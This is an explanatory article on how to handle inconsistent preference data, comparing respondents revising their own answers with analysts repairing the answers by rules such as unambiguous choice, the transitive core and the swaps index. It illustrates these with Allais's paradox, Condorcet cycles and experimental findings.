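# Inconsistent preference data: asking respondents to revise their answers or having analysts repair them

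## What inconsistent preference data are and the two ways to handle them

Preference data are records of which options people pick or say they like better. Economists collect them to learn how people value goods and risks, decision analysts to advise firms and governments, and AI developers to train models on the responses people prefer. The data are inconsistent when a person's answers conflict with each other or with a rule the person accepts. One way to handle such data is self-revision, in which respondents see their conflicting answers and may change them, keep them or decline to rank the options. The other is analyst repair, in which a rule or algorithm derives a consistent ordering or score from the answers without consulting the respondent again.

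### Preferences, pairs and axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that someone rates one thing against another rather than judging it good or bad on its own. A person can strictly prefer A to B or be indifferent, finding the two equally good. Researchers usually measure preferences through pairwise choice, in which a respondent sees two options and picks one. The pick may not reflect a strict preference, because a respondent who is indifferent or torn still has to choose.

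Economists judge choices against formal rules called axioms. The two that matter most here are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that a person facing any two options either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who neither prefers one nor is indifferent has an incomplete preference. Transitivity means that a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Anyone who satisfies both axioms over a finite list of options can rank the whole list, with ties allowed, and an analyst can then assign each option a number so that the preferred option always gets the higher one.

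### One cycle and three rankings

A person comparing three options in pairs might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. These answers form a cycle, also called an intransitivity. No scores can reproduce them, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Three pairs allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of answers. Six match the six possible rankings of three options, and the other two are this cycle and its reverse.

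Reversing any one of the answers is enough to get a ranking:

| Answer reversed | Resulting ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Each ranking in the table agrees with two of the answers and contradicts the third, so an analyst who looks for the ranking with the fewest disagreements finds a three-way tie. Each option comes first in one ranking, second in another and last in the remaining one. To break the tie, the analyst needs either information beyond the three answers, such as how strongly the person felt about each, or an arbitrary rule.

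A respondent who is shown the cycle has more choices and could reverse one answer, call the three options equal, decline to rank them, or stand by all three answers. Few forms record those replies separately. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. Students whose choices formed a cycle could either rank the options or tick a box to decline. To rank tied options, a student had to put them in some order, and students who stood by the cycle ticked the same box as those who had no idea which option they preferred. A follow-up question asked students why they had not ranked the options. In 45.6 percent of replies, they said they did not know which option they preferred, in 15.0 percent that the options were all equally good, and in 13.8 percent that ranking was too hard. Benjamin and colleagues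 concede that "don't know" and "too hard" could each mean an intransitive preference, an incomplete one, or too little effort.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

A cycle is a conflict among answers to different questions. Respondents who report how strongly they prefer one thing to another can give conflicting answers even without a cycle. *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*, by Greco, Siraj and Lundy, gives the example of a car buyer who says that price matters twice as much as speed, speed three times as much as looks, and price only three times as much as looks. The first two answers imply that price matters six times as much as looks.

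People also give different answers to the same choice when the description changes. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, recount the best-known case, Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment on an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read about the available programmes in terms of lives saved and another in terms of deaths, and their choices differed predictably. Because each group saw only one description, the result doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. Benjamin and colleagues gave the same students both versions of a choice, once as a chain of gambles and once as a single gamble with the same overall odds. Among those who came to both sessions of the study, 26.1 percent of the initial pairs of answers conflicted. In such cases the analyst may have a sound ranking for each description and has to decide which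 description to trust.

The remaining kind of inconsistency is a verdict that conflicts with a principle the person accepts. Cailloux and Destercke imagine a recruiter who studies past hiring decisions and finds a bias against some social group. The decisions may be perfectly consistent with one another but still conflict with the recruiter's own idea of fair hiring. An algorithm given only the decisions will reproduce the bias, whereas the recruiter can change the verdicts or rethink the principle.

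### Where a cycle can come from

*Comparative Rationality* (Ribeiro, 2023) lists incomplete preferences, intransitive preferences and mistakes among the reasons choices fail to fit an ordering. Splitting that list further, into five sources, helps in deciding between revision and repair.

The most mundane explanation is a slip, such as misreading a question or pressing the wrong key. People's judgment also varies. Tversky (1969, quoted by Cailloux and Destercke) observed that people who face the same pair repeatedly often switch between the two options, even when their tastes have not shifted systematically. If the person in the example really ranks the options A, B, C and slipped on the last question, only one of the three repairs is correct.

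Indifference produces cycles by chance. Someone who finds all three options equally good and picks between each pair at random will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Inconsistency can also arise when differences are too small to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but a drinker may clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

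An incomplete preference is easy to confuse with indifference, because in both cases the person cannot name a favourite. Adding a small bonus to one option helps to tell them apart. An indifferent person will choose the option that comes with an extra dollar, but someone torn between saving the pyramids of Giza and saving the giant panda will still be unable to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses the pyramids and the panda as its example, also sorts incomplete preferences by whether they can be resolved in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. In the first case, the person has a ranking but has not yet thought it through.

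Luce and Raiffa suggested in 1957 that forcing people to choose between incomparable options often leads to intransitivities. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested a broader version of the idea with menus drawn from five headsets. Some participants had to choose from every menu, while others could defer a choice at a small cost. Of the forced choosers, 57 percent were fully consistent, compared with 71 percent of those free to defer. Part of that gap arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, the figures were 57 and 61. The results are more informative when participants are grouped by indecisiveness, as measured by a personality questionnaire. Among the most indecisive third,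 47 percent were consistent when forced to choose and 78 percent when free to defer, while among the most decisive third the option to defer made almost no difference. However, cycles made up only of pairwise choices were rare in the headset data, so the experiment is better evidence about inconsistency in general than about the A, B, C pattern.

Other cycles arise because the person applies different criteria to different pairs. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a 1955 example about an academic with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). When the salaries are close, the academic chooses by rank, and so prefers A to B and B to C. When they are $1,000 apart, the academic chooses by pay, and so prefers C to A. Each answer has a sensible reason, but the academic has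 never had to weigh rank against pay across all three contracts at once.

When shown this, the academic might settle on a weighting or keep all three answers. If they keep all three, their preference is intransitive and settled. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, defends such preferences, arguing that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. Many people can imagine having one. Before making any choices, Benjamin and colleagues' students read about a game-show winner who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. In the first session, 54.4 percent of the students who took part in both sessions said they could imagine feeling that way. Their answers barely predicted how many cycles their later choices contained (the correlation was 0.074).

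There is little evidence that people hold settled cycles. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) had participants divide a budget among three risky assets 50 times. A person with complete but intransitive preferences who chose without error would produce cycles but no direct reversals. A direct reversal is choosing x when y was affordable and y when x was affordable. No participant fitted that description. Someone with a settled cycle who sometimes made mistakes would produce both cycles and direct reversals. For all but four participants, however, the smallest adjustment that removed the direct reversals also removed the longer cycles, so little inconsistency was left for a settled cycle to explain.

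The best-known argument against keeping cyclic preferences is the money pump. Someone who holds A and prefers C pays a small fee to swap, then pays again to swap C for B, then again to swap B for A, and ends up with A again but less money. The standard reply is that a person who foresees the whole series of offers can refuse to start trading. Gustafsson accepts that reply to the simple pump but constructs others that work against people who look ahead, while Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, holds that people with such preferences can protect themselves by sticking to the status quo. Even a successful money pump shows only that the person should give up at least one of the three answers, not which one.

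### What each course takes for granted

An analyst who turns a cycle into a single ranking assumes that the respondent had one to recover. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, make this assumption explicitly. They attribute cycles to decision errors and reverse whichever conflicting answer matters less. This is right when the respondent slipped, but the less the cause resembles a slip, the more of the repaired ranking comes from the analyst rather than the respondent.

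| Source of the cycle | What repair into one ranking gives | What self-revision can give |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The true ranking, if the rule reverses the right answer | The true ranking, if the person spots the slip |
| Indifference | An arbitrary order among equals | A tie, if the form allows one |
| Incomplete preference | A preference the person does not have | A refusal to rank, or a ranking made up on the spot |
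| Shifting criteria | A weighting that nobody put to the person | The person's own weighting, if they can find one |
| Settled intransitive preference | A false record | All three answers, kept |

Analysts who repair inconsistent answers don't have to produce a single ranking. Greco and colleagues suggest that such answers may reveal several coherent orderings in the same person, and they report how often each option wins across those orderings. For the A, B, C cycle, this approach would keep all three rankings and put A ahead of B in two of them. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it treats a simple mistake as if it were a second opinion.

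Self-revision assumes less about what caused a cycle but much more about the respondent. Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would prefer after full deliberation and without cognitive error. This is easy to accept for slips and for incomplete preferences that can resolve in only one way. It is harder to accept when a preference could resolve in several ways, because the person may give a consistent ranking when asked but might have given a different one if the interviewer had asked the question differently.

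### Cycles that belong to nobody

Everything so far concerns one person. A group can produce the same cycle although every member is perfectly consistent, as Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three voters rank the options as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 put A above B, voters 1 and 2 put B above C, and voters 2 and 3 put C above A. Majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The three ballots are also the three rankings that come from reversing one answer in the single person's cycle.

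The same majority arithmetic can produce a cycle in one person's preferences. Gustafsson cites an example from May (1954) in which a person scores options on three criteria and prefers whichever is better on at least two. An interviewer can ask that person whether all three criteria deserve equal weight, and the person may drop the two-out-of-three rule. Asking the three voters to reconsider would not help, because each voter's ballot is already consistent. They need a voting rule or a compromise, and choosing one is a question of fairness between people. Once an analyst pools comparisons from many respondents and discards the names, the two kinds of cycle look identical, and nobody can tell whether a cycle came from one person who could be asked to reconsider.

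## Arguments about who may correct a preference

In May 1952, during a lunch break at a symposium in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais put two hypothetical choices between gambles to the American statistician Leonard Savage. Savage's answers violated one of the axioms of rational choice he had come to present. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he reversed one answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". The dispute over whether respondents should revise inconsistent answers or analysts should repair them depends largely on what kind of error Savage made and whether anyone else could have corrected it.

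### Savage's reversal

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, give the choices in the dollar amounts that Savage published:

| Situation | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain | Gamble 2: 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | Gamble 3: 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing | Gamble 4: 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

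Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. Under expected utility theory, which follows from his axioms, a person gives each prize a value, multiplies it by the prize's probability and picks the gamble with the larger total. Let winning nothing be worth 0, $500,000 be worth u and $2,500,000 be worth v. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that u > 0.10v + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.10v. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that 0.10v > 0.11u, so no values of u and v fit both choices.

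To decide what to do about this, Savage imagined running all four gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

His argument then has five steps:

1. In each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so they give him no reason to pick either.
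2. On tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 is identical to Gamble 2.
3. He should therefore choose Gambles 1 and 3, or else Gambles 2 and 4.
4. If he knew that one of tickets 1 to 11 would come up, he would rather have the $500,000.
5. He therefore prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

Allais thought the original answers were reasonable and rejected the first step. According to *A Million for Sure*, an account on the writer George Szpiro's website, Allais explained the pattern by people's preference for security when they are close to certainty. Tickets 12 to 100 help make Gamble 1 a guarantee, whereas Situation 2 offers no guarantee that people could give up. Allais added that many people accept the axiom without much thought because "they do not realize all the implications".

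*Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the debate on subjective probabilities* recounts that in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg devised other simple problems in which people violate Savage's axioms. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, sided with Savage that year, arguing that reasonable people would comply once the axiom was explained to them. Allais and Raiffa both appealed to reflection but expected it to have opposite effects.

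Allais's problem as it stands involves no cycle, but Savage said much the same about cycles. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he had no trouble reversing one of the three preferences. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests treating the whole Allais dispute as one about transitivity and the reduction principle, under which only a gamble's prizes and their probabilities matter. Savage's own report can be read this way. He preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 when he looked at the tickets, but still felt drawn to Gamble 4 when he looked at the percentages. If each gamble is equally good under both descriptions, those two preferences form a cycle. He can remove it by dropping either preference or by denying that the descriptions are equivalent.

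### Which answer was the error?

The first three steps of Savage's argument show only that the pair of answers has to change. He could also have satisfied the axiom by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He settled which answer to change in the fourth step, by consulting his taste about a new choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, see nothing wrong with using that third choice to resolve the inconsistency, but they see no reason to think that it leads to the uniquely correct resolution.

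Dietrich and colleagues looked for an ordinary error behind Savage's first preference for Gamble 4, such as a misreading, a faulty inference or a lapse of self-control, and found none. Allais had given him every prize and every probability. They argue that Savage sided with the preference he formed while looking at the tickets because he approved of looking at gambles that way, which is also how his theory represents them.

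Savage's own analogy also leaves open which of two conflicting preferences is mistaken. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the bill to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. He then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio, and concludes that buying it would be a mistake. But people may care too much about small sums when they consider them alone, in which case his first inclination was right.

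Dietrich and colleagues also use the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning to describe how such a revision happens in the mind. On that account, a person can reason from existing preferences to a new one but cannot remove an old one by reasoning. Savage reasoned his way to preferring Gamble 3 while he still preferred Gamble 4, and when he saw the two side by side, he found that he no longer had the older preference. Someone else who followed the same steps might lose the newer preference instead, or might regain the older one on seeing the percentages again.

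Savage's case weakens the argument for analyst repair. An analyst would have found no flaw in either of his two answers, and knowing that together they violate an axiom does not help to choose between them. The case is more favourable to self-revision, because Savage could at least say which preference he stood by. But his revision is evidence only about his own preferences, and does not justify changing the same two answers in another person's questionnaire.

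### Gilboa's test

Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, offers a way to settle such disputes one person at a time. He calls behaviour rational for a person who sees an analysis of it and does not wish to change it. Regret caused by new facts does not count, so a gambler who regrets a losing bet may still have been rational. A choice was irrational if the person regrets it purely because of a theoretical argument, for example after a decision theorist points out that their preferences are cyclic.

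If this is the right test, respondents have to be asked to reconsider their own answers, because whether a violation is a mistake depends on how the person responds to the analysis, and the existing data do not include that response. Gilboa accepts that the test cannot be run on choice data alone and is hard to apply to organisations, animals or computer programs. An analyst could still make an informed guess from experiments showing how similar people responded. Such a guess would be a prediction of self-revision, so any authority it had would come from the authority of self-revision.

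Gilboa points out an awkward consequence of the test, which is that people can count as rational because they did not understand the objection to their answers. Suppose two people give Allais's pattern of answers and then hear a lecture on the axiom behind the theory. One understands it and wants to switch, while the other understands nothing and keeps the original answers. Under the definition, only the second person was rational. But it would be wrong to record that person's answers as an intentional violation, since nobody can reject an axiom without understanding it. Anyone who uses the test to show that people stand by their cycles therefore has to check that they understood the objection.

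A harder problem arises when two good explanations lead to different revisions. Someone who chose Gambles 1 and 4 could hear Savage's ticket argument and settle on 1 and 3. A different adviser could start from Situation 2 and say, "You gave up one percentage point of your chance of winning for a shot at a prize five times as large. Situation 1 offers the same trade." That person might instead settle on Gambles 2 and 4. Both explanations apply the axiom correctly, and the person might be content with either result. Similarly, the academic who ranks jobs sometimes by title and sometimes by salary could end up with opposite rankings depending on whether the conversation began with career or money.

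In a later refinement of the test, Gilboa and several co-authors call a decision objectively rational when the case for it would persuade every reasonable person, and subjectively rational when no argument would persuade the decision maker that it was wrong. An adviser may be able to convince almost anyone that three cyclic answers cannot all stand. Convincing them which one to drop may be harder, and several final rankings may each be subjectively rational. Self-revision gives the person a ranking they accept, which repair cannot guarantee, but it does not show that they had that ranking before the conversation. Researchers could vary the explanation and see whether the revisions change.

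### Why a second answer might be better evidence of welfare

The usual argument for trusting reconsidered choices is that they are closer to what people would choose after ideal deliberation. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, hold that limited attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control often lead people to choose differently from how they otherwise would. A second look directs people's attention to the conflict and gives them information about their own answers that they lacked when they considered each pair separately, though it removes none of these limits entirely.

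The philosopher Daniel Hausman's definition of a preference strengthens the argument. According to Infante and colleagues, he defines a preference as a ranking that someone makes after considering everything they think relevant. By that standard, a quick answer about one pair is little more than a first attempt. Hausman does not equate satisfying preferences with being well off, since people sometimes act on false beliefs or for the sake of others, but he thinks preferences are a sensible guide to welfare when they are self-interested, well informed and free of distortion.

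João Ferreira proposes a less demanding standard, which treats "confirmed choices", those people say they would want to make again, as evidence of welfare. Its practical advantage is that nobody needs a theory of perfect deliberation to apply it. However, people also confirm their choices on a particular day and in a particular mood, perhaps in front of an interviewer they want to please.

The appeal to ideal deliberation can also support analyst repair. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001), who imagine a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once gave conflicting answers to a survey about risky treatments. Bleichrodt and his co-authors would rather have the patient reconsider the answers in an interview. Since that is impossible, they would fit a model of how people actually respond to risk, remove the parts they regard as bias, and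 let the doctor act on what remains. Both the interview and the statistical correction aim to recover what the patient really prefers.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues deny that there is always something to recover. Their target is "preference purification", Hausman's name for reconstructing the preferences that people would have acted on without errors of reasoning. Their argument is roughly this:

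1. Purification treats a person's welfare as the satisfaction of the preferences they would have if they reasoned without error.
2. It can settle conflicting choices only if error-free reasoning would produce preferences that are complete and do not depend on context.
3. Nobody has described reasoning that would do this, or given psychological grounds for thinking that people are capable of it.
4. Analysts are therefore not entitled to assume that choices which vary with context contain errors.

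Infante and colleagues argue that analysts who purify preferences treat each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To show what is wrong with this picture, they imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They ask whether the display would still affect him if he had Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. It might, because Joe's values may not settle how much pleasure is worth how much health. If they don't, better reasoning won't settle it either, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking the more prominent item.

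They make a similar point about the unconscious patient. Many people treat the step from a 99 percent chance to certainty as larger than the step from 10 to 11 percent, which helps to explain Allais's pattern. Bleichrodt and his co-authors correct for this as if it were a misjudgment of the odds. But the respondents have just read the odds, and if asked the chance of a 1 percent outcome, they would presumably answer "1 percent".

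The objection does not rule out every repair. Infante and colleagues allow that customers who pay too much for identical electricity are probably making a mistake, because the analyst can rank the options by price without knowing anyone's tastes. They also accept what they call regularisation, in which an analyst tidies the data only to fit a model. An economist mapping unemployment, for example, has to assign one address to people who have two homes, but need not claim that it is the true one. A doctor could use Bleichrodt's method in the same way. When a respondent's answers form a cycle, an analyst may pick one of the three rankings for convenience but may not call it the respondent's real preference.

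Hausman replied that one can sometimes identify a person's underlying preference without supposing an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his sugar binges, it is fair to infer that these matter more to him than sweets. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally have regretted being unable to buy it. Asking him which setting best represents his true self doesn't solve the problem, because his answer may depend on where he is when he gives it.

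Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues object that nobody knows what an unbiased presentation is. For some pairs of options, people choose one but put a higher price on the other, and neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the distorted method.

The argument about Joe's regret applies to self-revision as well as repair. Someone who revises an answer in a quiet interview room may be no closer to a settled preference than they were at the keyboard. Yet Hausman's reply has some force when the evidence points mostly one way. If Joe regretted the cake in the cafeteria, at the mirror and a week later, it would be perverse to treat his preference as wholly open. An analyst can only learn this by asking Joe on several occasions, so the reply supports repeated self-revision more than repair. The objection also doesn't apply to self-revision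 if the revised answer is taken to show only that the person has now made up their mind.

Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, defends the field against Sugden's later criticisms and finds limitations in the alternative, which judges policies by the opportunities they give people. He had already conceded part of the objection in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008), which argues that attempts to infer true preferences face serious difficulties because many different accounts of a person's aims can fit the same choices. He and Antonio Rangel instead define welfare in terms of choice, ranking one option above another only where the person's choices do not conflict. Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, argues that their framework withstands Sugden's criticism.

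Bernheim's approach avoids the inner agent, but when choices conflict, it gives no ranking unless the analyst can discard some of them, for example because the person misunderstood the options. Savage understood Allais's gambles, so the analyst would keep both of his answers. His revised answer would be one more choice, and giving it more weight than the original would require a separate argument.

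### Is consistency worth having for its own sake?

Both approaches treat inconsistency as a problem to solve. One reason to doubt them is that consistent choices can be poor guides to welfare. Bernheim describes a person who always splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid guilt, but who would be happier if somebody else imposed an unequal split. Offering to let someone else impose it would not reveal this, because accepting would also bring guilt. The person's choices would contain no inconsistency for an analyst to repair or an interviewer to point out. Bernheim also cites work by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti showing that people who choose by going down a checklist can look exactly like people who maximise a single goal.

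Some inconsistent choices are sensible. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that this is true of choices that change with how the options are described. They use "error" for a breach of a rule in the laboratory and "mistake" for a bad choice with consequences in ordinary life, so neither word depends on whether the person would take the choice back. To show that one can occur without the other, they cite a patient who lost his sight at age three and regained it about 40 years later. He is not fooled by a well-known drawing in which two identical tabletops appear to have different shapes. He avoids the error because his brain has trouble interpreting depth, a handicap everywhere outside the laboratory.

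Sher and McKenzie argue that a description can carry information beyond its literal content. In an earlier experiment, participants acting as supervisors gave more money to a research team with 30 successes in 50 projects than to one with 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie then asked other participants to describe a strong or a weak team, and they mentioned successes more often when the team was strong. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore learns something about the speaker's opinion of the team. An analyst who forced the two budgets to match would discard that information, and so would an interviewer who told supervisors that the descriptions were equivalent.

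This defence has limits. Each version of the epidemic problem describes both programmes in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths, and McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown how that wording could convey a reason to favour one programme. For this problem, they rely instead on the idea that preferences can be incomplete. Suppose someone thinks that a point on the first of two scales is worth between two and three points on the second. That person can rank an option scoring 5 and 5 above one scoring 4 and 6, but cannot rank it against one scoring 4 and 7.5. If their choice between two options they cannot rank changes with the description, neither choice is worse by their own values.

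A cycle is harder to defend in this way. McKenzie and colleagues find transitivity much more compelling than completeness, and Hausman holds that the logic of comparing options all things considered requires transitivity. Baumann would dispute that as a general rule. But even someone who accepts transitivity need not rank all three options. They can leave some pairs unranked if they withdraw at least two of their three answers, since any two together imply the opposite of the third. For instance, they could keep A over B and say that they do not know how C compares with either.

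## Rules for inferring an ordering from inconsistent choices

An analyst who cannot question the respondent again needs a rule for turning conflicting choices into a ranking. Welfare economists have proposed several rules that use only the choices themselves and differ mainly in how they handle conflicts. To compare these rules, consider the person who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and suppose that this person picks A when offered all three options at once.

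### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They call this relation unambiguous choice.

With only the three pairwise answers, the rule reproduces the original cycle. Each pair comes up once, so "never chooses B when A is available" just means that the person chose A that one time.

The choice from all three options changes this:

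- **A over B** stands. The person could have had B instead of A twice, and took A both times.
- **B over C** stands. The person took B from the pair and A from the full set, so they never took C with B on offer.
- **C over A** falls, because the person took A from the full set while C was there.
- **A over C** fails too, because the person took C from the pair.

A therefore ranks above B, and B above C, but A and C are unranked. The relation no longer has a cycle, but it is not transitive, since transitivity would require A to rank above C. Bernheim and Rangel use these same choices as an example.

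The inferred ranking can never contain a cycle, provided the data include a choice from every finite set of options. Suppose there were a cycle, and the person had to choose from all the options in it. Whatever they chose, another option in the cycle would rank above it. This contradicts the definition of the ranking, under which a person never chooses an option when a higher-ranked one is available.

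Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no relation can make finer distinctions than theirs while still counting whatever the person picks from a set as one of the best options in that set. Other options can count as best too. The person picked C from A and C, but A is also a best option there because the person preferred it when B was also available. They defend this approach with the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam over any single alternative but buys nothing when there are thirty flavours. One could say that buying nothing was best, since the shopper chose it, or that strawberry was best, since the shopper chose it over each alternative in the simpler choices.

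The drawback of never overruling a choice is that the rule ignores how often each option is chosen. If someone picks A over B ninety-nine times and B over A once, the rule leaves the two unranked. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that the resulting relation is usually coarse and gets coarser as the data grow.

The guarantee against cycles depends on choices from larger sets, which a pairwise survey does not collect. Bernheim and Rangel note that a reliable model of the person's behaviour could predict the missing choices. A survey researcher who can still reach the respondents could instead ask them to make those choices, which is a smaller request than asking them to reconsider their earlier answers.

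### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, works from choices between every pair of options. He assumes that the person has a complete and transitive preference, which mistakes have distorted. His rule puts x at least as high as y if both of these hold for every option z:

1. If the choices show z to be at least as good as x, they also show z to be at least as good as y.
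2. If the choices show y to be at least as good as z, they also show x to be at least as good as z.

Roughly, anything that beats x must beat y as well, and x must beat anything that y beats.

The core does not rank A, B and C against one another, because none of the three answers in the cycle passes its test. A could rank above B only if C, which beats A, also beat B, but C loses to B. B cannot rank above C because A beats B but loses to C, and C cannot rank above A because B beats C but loses to A.

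Nishimura derives the rule from six conditions and proves that no other rule meets all of them. Two of the conditions require the analyst to infer only preferences that the choices showed and to keep any preference that belongs to no cycle. A third requires that the names of the options make no difference, which explains why the core is empty here. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the cycle unchanged. An analyst who ranks A over B and ignores names must therefore also rank B over C and C over A, and no transitive ranking contains all three. Any rule that treats the options alike, not only Nishimura's, has to leave this cycle unranked or declare some kind of tie.

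The core can keep many comparisons when the set is larger. In an example adapted from Nishimura, a viewer compares every pair of ten films, numbered 1 to 10, and picks the film with the higher number each time, except that they pick film 1 over film 10. This one odd answer creates eight three-way cycles (for example, film 1 beats film 10, which beats film 5, which beats film 1), and each of the 45 answers belongs to a cycle of some length. The core keeps all 28 comparisons among films 2 to 9 and drops the 17 that involve film 1 or film 10. This is cautious, since most people looking at the data would say that the viewer slipped on one question and would rank film 10 above film 5.

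The core can also rank two options when the person reports no preference between them. In the example of the thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, suppose that a drinker who likes less sugar notices only differences of 200 grains or more. They cannot tell cup 100 from cup 101. But they prefer cup 100 to cup 300 and cannot tell cup 101 from cup 300, so the core ranks cup 100 above cup 101. Nishimura proves that when indifference comes only from a fixed limit on perception like this, the core recovers the person's whole underlying ranking, as long as the best and worst options are more than twice that limit apart.

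### Choices between gambles

*The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) extends the idea to gambles, where people can violate the independence axiom as well as transitivity. Under independence, a person who prefers gamble p to gamble q should still prefer p when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. The rational core is the largest part of a person's choices that is transitive, satisfies independence and coheres with their other choices. Coherence means that if q ranks above r in the core and the person chose p over q, they should also have chosen p over r.

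Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove that an analyst can find the rational core by first taking the transitive core and then taking the largest part of it that satisfies independence. The steps must be done in that order because reversing them can include comparisons that are not in the rational core.

Savage's answers to Allais illustrate the rule. He at first chose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. The two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, so if the rational core of these answers ranked Gamble 1 above Gamble 2, independence (with a mild continuity condition) would put Gamble 3 above Gamble 4, contrary to his choice. By the same argument in reverse, the core cannot rank Gamble 4 above Gamble 3. It therefore ranks neither pair, although Savage ranked both after reflecting.

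Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok interpret the rational core as the comparisons a person is sure of. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, build a theory of choice on the same distinction between easy and hard comparisons, and they point out that nobody can observe which are which. Inferring sureness from choices goes wrong when someone makes a slip. If a person is certain that A is better than B, also prefers B to C, and then presses the wrong key when choosing between A and C, their answers form a cycle and the core is empty. This interpretation would then wrongly imply that they were not sure about A and B. It is safer to treat the core as a list of comparisons that the rest of the data do not call into question.

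### The swaps index

In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester look for the complete ranking closest to the choices. For each candidate ranking, they count the options in each choice set that rank above the one the person picked. Each of these options counts as one swap. They add up the swaps, giving more weight to more frequent choices, and select the ranking with the lowest total. That total, called the swaps index, also measures how inconsistent the person was.

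Here are the totals for the running example, with each choice observed once:

| Ranking, best first | Swaps for the three pairwise answers | Swaps for choosing A from all three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With the pairwise answers alone, three rankings tie at one swap each, the same three that come from reversing a single answer. The choice of A from the full set adds no swaps if A is ranked first, one if only C is ranked above A, and two if both B and C are. This breaks the tie in favour of A, B, C, whose one swap comes from the choice of C over A.

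Ties like the first one are unusual when the data record how often a person makes each choice. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that almost every possible set of frequencies has a unique closest ranking. Ties are a problem when each question is answered only once, as in many surveys, though they become rarer as the number of options grows. An analyst who knows how strongly the person felt about each answer can also break a tie by weighting some swaps more heavily.

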